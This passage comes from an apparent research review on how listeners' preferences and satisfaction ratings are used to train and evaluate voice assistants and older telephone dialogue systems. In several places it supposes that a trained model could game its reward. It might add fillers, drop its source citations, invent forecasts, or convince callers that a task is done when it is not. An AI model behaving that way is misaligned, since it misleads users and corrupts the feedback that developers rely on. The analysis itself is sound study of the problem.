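Cho and colleagues didn't test whether their adapted models became less accurate. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, warn that forcing a model to reason in speech-friendly language can harm its reasoning, because working through a problem often takes long, structured text that people wouldn't want to hear. On college-level science problems, a text model that wrote out its reasoning got 51 per cent right, while a related speech model trained to give speech-friendly answers got 21 per cent. The two models differ in other ways, so style explains at most part of the gap. Woo and colleagues propose having one model reason in text while a smaller one turns the reasoning into spoken sentences as it arrives.

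A Japanese follow-up, *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, did test for side effects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated SpeechPref into Japanese and added pairs that an AI model had scored for how well they suited speech. They used DPO, along with ordinary training on the preferred answers, to adapt a model that takes in speech and writes text for text-to-speech software to read. An AI judge then scored its answers from 1 to 5 on two versions of a Japanese test. On the written-style version, which has 36 tasks, the judge scored answers for accuracy and following instructions. On the spoken-style version, which has 34 of the same tasks, an accurate answer could score no more than 3 if it contained features such as bullet points.

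| Model | Written-style score | Spoken-style score | Words (spoken-style test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.97 | 2.91 | 326 |
| With a spoken-style instruction | not tested | 2.94 | 66 |
| After preference training | 3.78 | 2.97 | 302 |
| With both | not tested | 3.44 | 78 |

The instruction and the training each did little for the spoken-style score on their own, but together they raised it by half a point. The instruction shortened answers by 80 per cent, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may have been too much. With training, the answers became slightly longer and better, much as Falcon's did.

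The written-style score fell by 0.19. Zhao and colleagues expected a small drop and attribute it partly to the written test favoring written style. Some of the drop could also be a loss of accuracy, but we can't tell how much from a single overall score. When they trained on SpeechPref alone, the spoken-style score rose as they increased the weight of DPO, but the written-style score fell at the highest weights.

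These results are weak evidence of what Japanese listeners prefer. The human choices in SpeechPref were about English recordings, and translation can change how long or formal an answer sounds. The finished models were also scored by the AI judge, not compared by listeners, although one native speaker listened to the test's reference answers and corrected them. The written-style test has so few tasks that a drop of 0.19 amounts to about seven points across the whole test.

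### Reward models and rules that replace listeners

Many later projects start from assumptions about what listeners want. *UltraVoice* (2025), a dataset of spoken conversations, uses an instruction that bans lists and brackets and keeps answers between 15 and 30 seconds long. *EVA-Bench* has its AI judge check for two to four sentences per turn and a summary in place of a long list. *SageLM* (2025) trains a judge of speech partly on GPT-4's ratings of written answers that text-to-speech programs then read aloud. Rules like these are inexpensive and probably catch the most obvious faults, but they can't reveal a preference that the people who wrote them didn't expect.

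*SDiaReward* applies the same approach to a reward model for colloquial speech. The researchers built each of its 13,356 preference pairs with the winner already decided. For 2,500 pairs, AI models wrote a formal dialogue and then rewrote it with fillers such as "yeah" and "uh", sentence fragments and other features of casual speech. The same text-to-speech software read both versions, and the casual one always counts as better. Each of the other pairs contains a recording of people talking and a synthetic copy of the same words, and the human recording always wins.

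The larger version of the reward model picked the designated winner in 97.2 per cent of the casual-speech test pairs and 96.6 per cent of the human-versus-synthetic pairs. The casual-speech task is easy, presumably because the wording reveals the answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.8 per cent on it without special training. Gemini scored only 72.6 per cent on the human-versus-synthetic pairs.

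People agreed with the labels less often than the reward model did. In a check of 75 pairs, human raters chose the labelled winner 83.5 per cent of the time, but that figure includes pairs the researchers selected because the model's predictions were very confident, uncertain or wrong. On the 20 pairs picked at random, agreement was 76.7 per cent. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that the reward model has learned the labelling rule more closely than it has learned people's taste. The researchers haven't yet used the reward model to train a dialogue model. If they did, the dialogue model could raise its score by adding "uh" throughout its replies, whether or not listeners liked it.

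Newer evidence also casts doubt on the rule that listeners always prefer human speech. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played people a customer's words followed by two versions of the same reply, one from an actor and one from text-to-speech software. Listeners asked which voice sounded more like a real person picked the synthetic one 19 per cent of the time, while those asked which agent they would rather talk to picked it 36 per cent of the time. The most popular of the six synthetic systems was chosen about as often as the actors, at 49 per cent.

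*SDiaReward* takes most of its human recordings from podcasts and interviews, where people may value a human voice more than they do on a service call. If its rule were used to predict whom call-centre customers want to talk to, it would mislabel more than a third of the pairs. *SDiaReward* also found that its casual rewrites led the text-to-speech software to pause and breathe more realistically, but listeners may not want realistic pauses. When Girard and colleagues compared synthetic voices with each other, listeners tended to favour faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses.

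## Can listeners notice factual errors? Experiments with voice assistants

The SpeechPref survey couldn't show whether people notice errors when listening, because nearly every answer got full marks for correctness. Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, tested this by adding errors to short factual answers, which some people read and others heard. In all four experiments, with about 2,000 people overall, listeners distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones less clearly than people who read the same words on a search page or in an online encyclopedia.

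Psychologists call this separation discernment. It is the difference between how credible people find accurate and inaccurate information. If a group rates the credibility of accurate answers 6 out of 7 and inaccurate ones 5, its discernment is 1 point. Discernment matters more for training than overall credibility. If hearing an answer added half a point to every rating, a reward model trained only on listeners' ratings would learn the same thing as before, since only differences between rewards count. If hearing raised the ratings of inaccurate answers alone, the reward model would penalize inaccurate answers less.

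### Errors in search results

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, told 399 people in Germany that they were evaluating a new product called Yoursearch. Half thought it was a search engine and saw each answer displayed as a single search result. The others thought it was a smart speaker and heard Amazon's Alexa voice read the same text. The questions covered health risks such as those of e-cigarettes, simple facts such as the number of bones in the body, and what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. Some answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Each person got three of these answers and three accurate ones.

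After each answer, participants rated how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it, from 1 (very badly) to 7 (very well). Gaiser and Utz averaged the three ratings, then repeated the experiment with 398 new people.

| Experiment | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, read | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First, heard | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
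| Repeat, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Repeat, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

The figures for the first experiment come from the paper's statistical model. The paper's text reports the same average for accurate answers, 5.79, in both groups, but this doesn't fit the groups' overall averages and is probably the average for readers and listeners combined. Using 5.79 would put discernment at 0.63 for readers and 0.31 for listeners, making listeners' discernment about half of readers'. With the model's figures, it was a little under two-thirds, as in the second experiment.

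Hearing answers rather than reading them reduced discernment by an estimated 0.21 points in the first experiment and 0.19 in the repeat, but reductions as small as 0.05 or as large as 0.35 would also fit the data. Most of the change came from inaccurate answers, which scored about a third of a point higher when people heard them. This increase is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24 and 0.23), which researchers usually call a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 57 per cent of the time a randomly chosen listener would rate an inaccurate answer higher than a randomly chosen reader would.

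Readers weren't especially good at noticing factual errors either. They rated answers containing false information above 5 out of 7, so many of them must have missed the errors or thought them minor.

Gaiser and Utz also varied the source. Some answers named a trusted source, such as a public authority or broadcaster, others named a weaker one, such as a lifestyle magazine, and the rest named none. In the first experiment, readers rated answers without a source (5.37) almost as low as those with a weak source (5.30), and both below those with a trusted source (5.65). Listeners rated answers without a source (5.79) about the same as those with a trusted source (5.80), and gave lower ratings only to those with a weak source (5.40).

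The repeat experiment confirmed only part of this. Listeners again rated unsourced answers about as highly as those from trusted sources (5.91 and 5.81), but this time readers did too (5.58 and 5.60), so the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. For training, the pattern among listeners, which appeared in both experiments, matters more than how they compare with readers. If leaving out the source doesn't lower an answer's rating and naming a weak one lowers it by 0.4 points, a model trained on such ratings could learn to stop naming its sources.

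In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, people who found a topic more relevant to their lives distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate answers. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that these people may have skimmed because they thought they already knew the answer.

### An encyclopedia, a chatbot and a voice assistant

Unlike a search page, a smart speaker speaks its answers and replies to questions as a person would. To separate the effects of these two differences, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) added a chatbot that types to the comparison in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They analysed ratings from 556 people in the United Kingdom in June 2023 and from another 666 in October. Each person saw a page that looked like Wikipedia, watched videos of ChatGPT typing its answers, or watched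 videos of Alexa speaking them. The wording was the same in all three formats.

Half of the answers were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors each. Some errors were false statements of fact, and others were contradictions, which a person could catch without knowing anything about the subject. The answer about wolves, for instance, correctly advised making loud noises but said the purpose was to avoid being noticed. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes another answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then said that about 80 per cent of patients don't have the typical symptoms.

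Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. (The paper describes the scale as seven points in one place and five in another.) Discernment was lower for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia page in both experiments, but the chatbot's ranking differed between the two.

| Comparison | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | Lower for voice (p < 0.001) | Lower for voice (p = 0.008) |
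| Voice and typed chat | Lower for voice (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (p = 0.67) |
| Typed chat and encyclopedia page | No clear difference (p = 0.21) | Lower for typed chat (p = 0.03) |

These effects were small. Anderl and colleagues measured them with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. The effect of format on discernment accounted for 3 per cent in June and 2 per cent in October. An answer's accuracy accounted for 22 per cent in June but only 6 per cent in October.

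Discernment also depended on the topic. In June, people who heard Alexa or watched ChatGPT answer the question about bones rated the inaccurate version slightly higher than the accurate one. Anderl and colleagues dropped that question from the October experiment, along with the one about wolves, which people had found less credible overall. The October experiment therefore covered only four topics: appendicitis, Slovenia, the Titanic and hookah smoking.

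In October, half of the participants got versions without the names or logos of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa. Removing the brands made no detectable difference, so people weren't simply reacting to what they already thought of Alexa. People rated the same words as more credible from the voice assistant than on an encyclopedia page, but when asked which sources they trusted in general, online encyclopedias came first in both experiments. A developer who asks users whether they trust a voice assistant could therefore misjudge how readily they believe what it tells them.

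### Why errors get past listeners

After the last answer, Anderl and colleagues asked participants about their experience. Participants rated effort from 0 to 100 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Experience | Voice | Typed chat | Encyclopedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2023** | | | |
| Ease of processing | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
| Mental effort | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Sense of an intelligent being | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
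| Enjoyment | 4.60 | 4.96 | 5.24 |
| **October 2023** | | | |
| Ease of processing | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Mental effort | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Sense of an intelligent being | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Enjoyment | 4.32 | 4.99 | 4.53 |

Enjoyment is the easiest explanation to rule out. In June, people enjoyed the voice assistant least, and in October they enjoyed it no more than the encyclopedia page. People who enjoyed the experience more rated the answers as more credible, so this should have lowered the voice assistant's credibility ratings.

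Ease of processing probably wasn't the main influence either. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe information that is easy to take in, but participants in both experiments found the voice harder to process than either kind of text, which should have made them believe it less. Listeners also didn't report trying significantly less hard, although people may not judge their own effort well.

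A more promising explanation is that listeners can't reread. To notice the contradiction about appendicitis, a listener has to remember the symptoms from the previous sentence, while a reader can look back at them. This fits the June results, in which discernment was lower for voice than for typed chat. It doesn't explain why typed chat did worse than the encyclopedia page in October, because viewers could reread whatever ChatGPT had already typed.

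*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) provides further evidence that being able to reread isn't the only factor. In its experiment, 2,165 people in the United States asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers on screen, and some people also heard a synthetic voice read them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, although they had the same text to look back at. They were no more likely to call the system trustworthy overall, and just as likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The experiment didn't include planted errors, so it shows that a voice can make information more believable but not that it makes errors harder to find.

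Listeners may miss some errors because they don't catch the words. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reading with listening in *CHAIN-OF-TALKERS (COTALK)*, which presents a method for describing images in which each person adds to what others have already described. Eight people answered five questions per image about the descriptions. When they read the descriptions, they got every question right and took 55 seconds on average. When they listened, they took 70 seconds and got 94 per cent right, even though they replayed the recordings about twice.

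That loss seems too small to explain the drop in discernment. If a listener catches each detail 94 per cent of the time, and the misses are independent, the listener will catch both halves of a contradiction 88 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.94). In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, discernment fell by more than a third. The comparison is rough, because Shen and colleagues tested only eight people and used different material, and people who hear an answer once probably miss more than people who can replay it.

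The remaining explanation, suggested by Anderl and colleagues, is that people expect machines that reply to them to be truthful. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people normally expect this of each other in conversation. In both experiments, people felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they got answers from Alexa or ChatGPT than when they read the encyclopedia page. Those who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible. But the feeling was, if anything, slightly stronger with ChatGPT than with Alexa, so it can't explain why listeners did worse than ChatGPT's viewers in June. The researchers also didn't vary the feeling independently, so something else may have caused both the feeling and the higher credibility ratings.

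A newer experiment supports the idea that conversation matters even without sound. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed two true and two false health claims in Polish to 405 people, mostly students. The claims appeared in still images of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

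| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

People rated true claims about the same in every format, but they found false ones more credible in a conversation or a forum post. Frequent chatbot users rated the false claims in the ChatGPT conversation about as highly as people who rarely used chatbots. The formats also differed in other ways, since the article had a photograph and the forum post had a username that suggested health expertise. The study tested only two false claims, one of them about drinking urine as a treatment, so the results might differ on other topics.

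Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation both reduce discernment, which seems the best reading of mixed results. Their design can't rule out pace as another explanation, because Alexa's speech and ChatGPT's typing both arrived at a fixed pace, while people could read the encyclopedia page at their own speed. Pace can't explain the Polish results, though, because everyone there saw still images.

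The relevant comparison depends on whose ratings a developer would replace with listeners' ratings. People who rate chatbot answers usually read them in a conversation already, so they resemble ChatGPT's viewers more than the encyclopedia's readers. Listeners showed clearly less discernment than ChatGPT's viewers in June, but the difference was not detectable in October. The evidence that listeners catch fewer errors than people who read a chatbot's answers is therefore weaker than the headline comparison with an encyclopedia suggests.

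### Voices that sound trustworthy

A voice can also make its speaker seem more or less trustworthy, whatever the speaker says. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies of this, ten of them on voice assistants and other machines. Most looked at pitch, but pitch alone did not reliably predict trust. Some studies found that listeners trusted higher voices more, others found the reverse, and several found no relationship. How pitch changes may matter more. In one study, listeners trusted speakers more when their pitch was high at the start and end of an utterance and lower in the middle.

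Confidence is harder to measure, because no single property of sound captures it. The closest evidence is about speaking speed. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite research in which faster speakers seemed more competent, credible and trustworthy. In Girard and colleagues' study, listeners also tended to prefer faster synthetic voices for customer service. A faster voice may therefore get higher ratings both because it seems more competent and because listeners prefer how it sounds, and neither reason depends on accuracy.

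Accent can mislead listeners in a similar way. The review describes an experiment in which people preferred a voice assistant that shared their accent, regardless of its expertise. If most raters come from one region, their ratings could favour voices from that region even when other voices give better answers.

These studies mostly measured trust in a speaker rather than belief in a particular statement. Their relevance also depends on how developers collect preferences. Pitch and accent can't favour either answer in a pair if the same text-to-speech voice reads both, but they can if the answers come from different systems or from an end-to-end model whose delivery varies between attempts. If listeners pick the brisker of two answers because it sounds more reliable, the model may learn to speak briskly whether or not its answers are correct.

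### How far the results apply to people talking to an assistant

The participants in the IWM experiments listened to recorded answers to questions the researchers had chosen, rather than talking to a voice assistant. They had to rate each answer's credibility straight away, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. Gaiser and Utz point out that people often do something else while they use a smart speaker, which could lead them to miss more errors than the participants did. But people who ask their own questions may know more about the subject, and they can ask the assistant to repeat or explain something that sounded odd.

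Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger in real use, when people take part in the exchange themselves. They excluded the roughly 7 per cent of participants who admitted looking up the facts during the experiment. Checking was equally common in all three formats, but someone driving or cooking can't check as easily as someone at a computer.

The basic result has held up in two countries and two languages. But Utz worked on both papers, which share several questions, and every spoken answer came from Alexa. Separate teams ran the other experiments, but *Believing Anthropomorphism* had no planted errors, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used no sound.

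These Alexa recordings also date from 2023 or earlier, and researchers don't seem to have repeated the test with the voice models of 2025 and 2026, which sound more human and can hold a conversation. The newer models probably make fewer errors, but we don't know whether people would notice the remaining ones. Lifelike speech could make people more trusting, but being able to interrupt and ask questions could help them catch mistakes.

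Gaiser continued this research in her doctoral thesis, which she defended in March 2026. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), she found that people like the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question the answers. She sees promise in features that let users check an answer by voice, provided people use them.

### What missed errors would do to training

An invented example shows how a modest loss of discernment could affect a model. A rater hears two answers to a factual question. One is accurate, and the other contains an error but sounds better, perhaps because it is livelier. The rater notices the error with probability d and then always chooses the accurate answer. A rater who doesn't notice the error goes by how the answers sound and chooses the accurate one with probability q. The accurate answer therefore wins with probability:

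P = d + (1 − d)q

Suppose q is 0.4, so the accurate answer would win 40 per cent of the time if nobody noticed the error. The last column shows the reward gap that best fits each result under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Chance of noticing the error (d) | Accurate answer wins | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 0.17 | 50% | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 46% | −0.16 |

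When d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the accurate answer still wins most of the time, but the reward for accuracy shrinks by almost three-quarters. When d is below about 0.17, training favours the inaccurate answer. The break-even point is (0.5 − q)/(1 − q), so it rises if the inaccurate answer sounds even better. If q were 0.2, raters would have to notice the error 37.5 per cent of the time for the two answers to win equally often.

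Adding raters helps only above the break-even point. If nine people vote independently and the majority decides, with q at 0.4 and d at 0.3, the accurate answer wins 69 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a single rater. With d at 0.1, it wins only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a single rater, because more votes make the group's mistaken preference more consistent. Nine raters were enough to make listeners' average ratings reliable in the 2026 rating experiment, but reliable ratings can still favour a factually wrong answer.

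The IWM experiments measured ratings rather than d, but they can give a rough idea of how much d might fall for listeners. If every error that someone notices lowers the answer's rating by the same number of points, discernment is proportional to d. Listeners' discernment in Gaiser and Utz's experiments was a little under two-thirds of readers', so if we guess that d is 0.6 for readers, it would be about 0.38 for listeners. The accurate answer would then win about 63 per cent of the time, down from 76. This drop in d is smaller than the one in the table, from 0.6 to 0.3.

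The simplified example assumes that all raters are equally observant, that nobody mistakes a correct statement for an error, and that noticing an error always determines which answer a rater prefers. In practice, a rater may notice a small mistake and still prefer the livelier answer. The same calculation would apply to a caller who wrongly believes that a voice agent has completed a task, though the caller may have no way of noticing the error at the time.

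The IWM participants rated one answer at a time. A rater who hears two answers that disagree, such as 206 bones in one and 260 in the other, could notice a problem, but one who doesn't know the right number would still have to guess or look it up. Someone who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single spoken answer doesn't get that warning.

Developers could reduce the problem by having one group check the facts in a transcript while listeners judge how well the answer works aloud. In Shen and colleagues' test, reading was faster and more accurate than listening, so checking transcripts would probably cost less than asking listeners to play each answer several times.

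## What callers' satisfaction scores measured: the PARADISE studies of telephone systems

Unlike the people in the IWM experiments, who had no use for the answers they rated, callers who tested the telephone systems of the 1990s had a job to finish, such as finding a train. Researchers could therefore compare the callers' ratings with what the system had done for them. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts a caller's satisfaction from the events of the call. Researchers fitted the formula to some callers' ratings and could then use it to score unrated calls, which makes it an early relative of the reward model. On real systems, satisfaction depended heavily on whether callers felt understood and believed the job was done, and less clearly on whether it was actually done.

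### How PARADISE scores a call

PARADISE assumes that a dialogue system exists to satisfy its users. Satisfaction should rise with task success and fall with costs, such as a long call or having to repeat oneself:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, each cᵢ measures a drawback of the call, such as its length in seconds or its number of errors, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that seconds and error counts can go into the same sum. To find the weights, researchers ask callers to rate their calls and fit the formula to the ratings with linear regression.

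Kappa is the share of details that the caller and the system got right, corrected for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share they got right, and P(E) is the share they would get right by chance. Suppose a system only has to find out whether a caller wants to travel in the morning or the evening. If both are equally likely, chance gives 50 per cent, so a system that is right 90 per cent of the time has a kappa of 0.8. With four equally likely cities, chance gives 25 per cent, so a system that is right 90 per cent of the time has a kappa of 0.87.

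Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method on invented data for two train timetable systems. System A confirms each detail before moving on, while system B carries on and leaves the caller to object. Every call involves four details: two cities, a part of the day and a departure time. A gets 79.5 per cent of them right and B gets 59 per cent. Chance would give 7.9 per cent, so kappa is 0.78 for A and 0.56 for B. But A's callers sit through far more repair, meaning utterances spent sorting out a misunderstanding. For 16 of these invented calls, the best-fitting formula was:

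Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repair utterances)

In one of the calls, A gets all four details right but needs 30 repair utterances. The call's kappa is 0.73 standard deviations above average and its repair count is 0.93 above, so it scores 0.40 × 0.73 − 0.78 × 0.93, or about −0.43. In another, B gets only two of the four details right, with 18 repair utterances, but scores higher, at about −0.30. B also has the higher average score, 0.44 against −0.44, although with so few calls the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07). The data are made up, but they show how a formula fitted to satisfaction can give a higher score to the system that does its job less well.

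### What predicted satisfaction on real systems

ELVIS, an AT&T system, read people's email to them over the telephone. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, fitted PARADISE to calls to ELVIS in which people had to find details such as the time and place of a meeting. (The online copy is dated 2011, but the work is from about 2000.) Each caller then filled in a survey scored from 8 to 40.

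Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), tried the method on a weather service at the University of Ljubljana. A hidden person interpreted what callers said, so callers were almost never misheard. This person also decided how to respond in the first experiment, but software made those decisions in the second.

| System | Data | What predicted satisfaction, with weights | Variation explained |
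|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS | 219 calls, 73 people | Accurate recognition (0.54), belief that the task was done (0.27), "I didn't understand" replies (0.15), barge-ins (−0.09) | 39% |
| Weather, person in charge | 76 people | Replies that the information was unavailable (−0.69), prompts to choose from available data (−0.16) | 58% |
| Weather, software in charge | 68 people | Checks on what was said earlier (−0.30), time per task (−0.23), kappa (0.18) | 26% |

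ELVIS's formula did about as well on calls that Walker had held back from the fitting, so its fit wasn't just specific to the calls used to build it. It still left more than 60 per cent of the variation in ratings unexplained. The weather figures look better partly because Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about a tenth of the data as outliers. With those outliers included, the formulas explained 44 and 18 per cent of the variation.

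Oddly, "I didn't understand" replies raised satisfaction with ELVIS. Callers may have preferred these replies to wrong guesses. But the recognition score also took the replies into account, and overlap between two predictors can distort their weights.

The two weather formulas have no predictor in common, although they describe versions of one service and use the same survey. Walker and colleagues had warned in 1997 against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and this result supports their warning. A developer who reused an old formula to train a new system could reward things its callers no longer cared about.

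The weight of −0.69 is the most troubling number in the table. The weather source had many gaps, and callers gave lower ratings when the system truthfully said it had no data. A language model trained on such ratings could learn to invent a forecast. Han and colleagues similarly found that users of Meta's chatbot tend not to reward refusals. In the second weather experiment, though, "no data" replies no longer predicted satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute this to the new software, which flexibly directed callers to information it did have. The callers were different people, so the software may not explain the whole change, but it is probably better for a model to learn to say "I have no forecast for the village, but I do have one for the region" than to say nothing or invent a forecast.

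The weather experiments may be a better guide to current assistants than ELVIS is, because speech recognition has improved so much. Hajdinjak and Mihelič argue that recognition errors hide the effects of everything else that callers care about. When a person did the listening instead of a speech recognizer, the ratings could reflect the quality of the answers and the handling of the conversation.

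### Believing that the task is done

The formula uses ELVIS callers' yes-or-no answers about whether they had completed the task. Callers also had to write down what they had found out, which Walker could have checked against an answer key. Walker explains in a footnote that in earlier results, callers' perception of success had predicted their satisfaction better than the objective measure.

There is little evidence that satisfaction depends more on whether callers believe they completed the task than on whether they did. The footnote gives no figures, and kappa averaged 0.94 and 0.98 in the weather experiments, so there was hardly any failure to measure. In the first experiment, perceived completion was related to satisfaction but dropped out of the formula once the "no data" replies were included. In the second, actual success stayed in the formula with a small weight. The claim is still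 probably true, since someone who is told the wrong meeting room has no reason to complain until they get there.

ELVIS's weights suggest roughly how much reward a system in training would gain from a caller's false belief that the task was complete. About 85 per cent of callers thought they had completed the task, so the standard deviation of their answers is 0.36. Changing an answer from no to yes is therefore a move of 2.8 standard deviations, which, at a weight of 0.27, raises predicted satisfaction by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The increase is the same whether the system found the right message or only convinced the caller that it had. Convincing the caller is often easier, and the two can't be told apart in training unless somebody checks the outcome.

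Satisfaction and success can also be only weakly related in software that doesn't talk. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law in which efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction had an average correlation of only about 0.2, which means that one measure accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in another. However, the 2009 paper itself presents evidence that such measures reflect a common quality.

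### Two systems trained on different scores

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, had proposed that a system could use the fitted formula to learn from its calls. Walker did this with ELVIS. During the 219 training calls, ELVIS chose at random between different ways of leading the conversation, summarising a folder and reading out messages. Walker used the formula to score each finished call, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm gave higher values to choices that tended to lead to high-scoring calls. The trained version made the choices with the highest values, apart from one simplification in how it summarised folders. Six new people then made 18 calls to it.

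NJFun, which helped callers find things to do in New Jersey, learned from task success instead. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, again the date of the online copy), Singh, Litman and colleagues gave it 42 choices to learn, each with two options, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible strategies. Some choices were whether to ask an open or a narrow question, and others were whether to confirm what the recogniser had heard. A call earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time of day, and −1 otherwise. The researchers took this score from the system's logs, so it didn't depend on the caller's opinion. They trained NJFun on 311 calls from 54 AT&T employees and tested it on 124 calls from 21 others.

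| Measure | Training calls | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| **ELVIS, trained on predicted satisfaction** | | |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Callers who believed the task was done | 85% | 94% |
| Length of call | 312 seconds | 369 seconds |
| Barge-ins per call | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| **NJFun, trained on actual completion** | | |
| Exact completion | 52% | 64% |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 |
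| Caller's verdict (−1 bad, 1 good) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 |

Each system improved on the score it learned from. ELVIS's callers were happier with the trained system (p = 0.047), though there were only six of them. They were also more likely to believe that they had completed the task, but Walker doesn't report whether they had, so it's unclear whether the trained system was more useful.

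NJFun's exact completion rate rose by 12 points (p = 0.059), and the partial-credit measure improved more clearly (p = 0.029). None of the callers' ratings changed significantly. With 21 test callers, a modest change in ratings would have been hard to detect. The strict definition of success may also have excluded results that callers valued, since it counted a search as a failure if it returned the right winery in a longer list. Still, a developer who had only the ratings would have had no clear evidence that the training improved the system.

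The benefit also depended on callers' experience with the system. Each caller attempted six tasks. Exact completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent on the last four but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on the first two, although that drop could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the system had learned to suit people who already knew it. Voice products that learn mostly from their regular users could develop the same bias against newcomers.

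A score for a whole call doesn't show which moment pleased or annoyed the caller, so the 1997 paper proposed applying the fitted weights to parts of a call as well. In the invented timetable data, system A's way of correcting a misheard departure city scores −0.28 and system B's scores 0.45, so B's would be the better choice by this formula. Walker later suggested calculating such scores during a call. The method assumes that whatever makes people like a whole call also makes them like each part of it, which Walker and colleagues said needed testing.

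### What callers rewarded and punished

ELVIS's callers would accept a slower call if the system understood them. In some training calls, ELVIS led by asking for one thing at a time ("Which sender?"). In others, the caller could say "Read me my messages from Kim." The calls that ELVIS led took longer on average (339 seconds, compared with 296), but they had higher scores for recognition (0.88, compared with 0.72) and satisfaction (28.9, compared with 25.0). Modern recognisers can usually understand callers who speak freely, so the narrow questions are out of date, though callers may still prefer being understood to having a faster call.

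A system that recovers well from misunderstandings can make up for some speech recognition errors. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, describe tests of nine travel-planning systems in 2000 and 2001, with a total of 1,904 conversations. Recognition errors reduced task completion less in 2001 than in 2000. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* attributes this to better strategies for completing tasks despite the errors.

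Spoken lists take time and memory. ELVIS could summarise five emails by sender and subject in 45 words, or by sender alone in 23, which at 150 words a minute takes 18 seconds or about 9. The training slightly favoured the full version early in a call and the short one after that, and Walker used the short one throughout the test. Walker had earlier found that the best way to talk to someone depends on the complexity of the task and the listener's working memory capacity. ELVIS's result fits that idea but doesn't prove it, because the formula contained no measure of memory. The short summaries may have done better because they left less to misunderstand.

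Delay is harder to assess. ELVIS's survey included questions about whether the pace was appropriate and how often the system was sluggish, and fetching the mail could take about ten seconds. But ELVIS's formula included neither elapsed time nor response time. In the second weather experiment, longer tasks lowered satisfaction, yet measures from the logs accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in how callers rated the pace. People may judge pace by whether a pause seems justified, which timing can't measure.

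Barge-ins show that inferring displeasure from behaviour can be misleading. They had a small negative weight in ELVIS's formula, but barge-ins doubled after the system was trained, while satisfaction rose. The trained system began reading the first matching message straight away, so callers probably interrupted it once they had heard enough.

### Questionnaires made for speech

All these results depend on what the surveys measured. PARADISE adds up callers' answers to eight questions, from whether the system was easy to understand to whether they would use it regularly. According to Hajdinjak and Mihelič, the usability researchers Kate Hone and Robert Graham objected that the questions came from neither theory nor careful testing, and that adding up the answers only makes sense if the questions all measure the same thing. For example, on a five-point scale, a caller's total stays the same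 if their rating for "Did the system understand what you said?" falls from five to one while their ratings on four other questions each rise by one.

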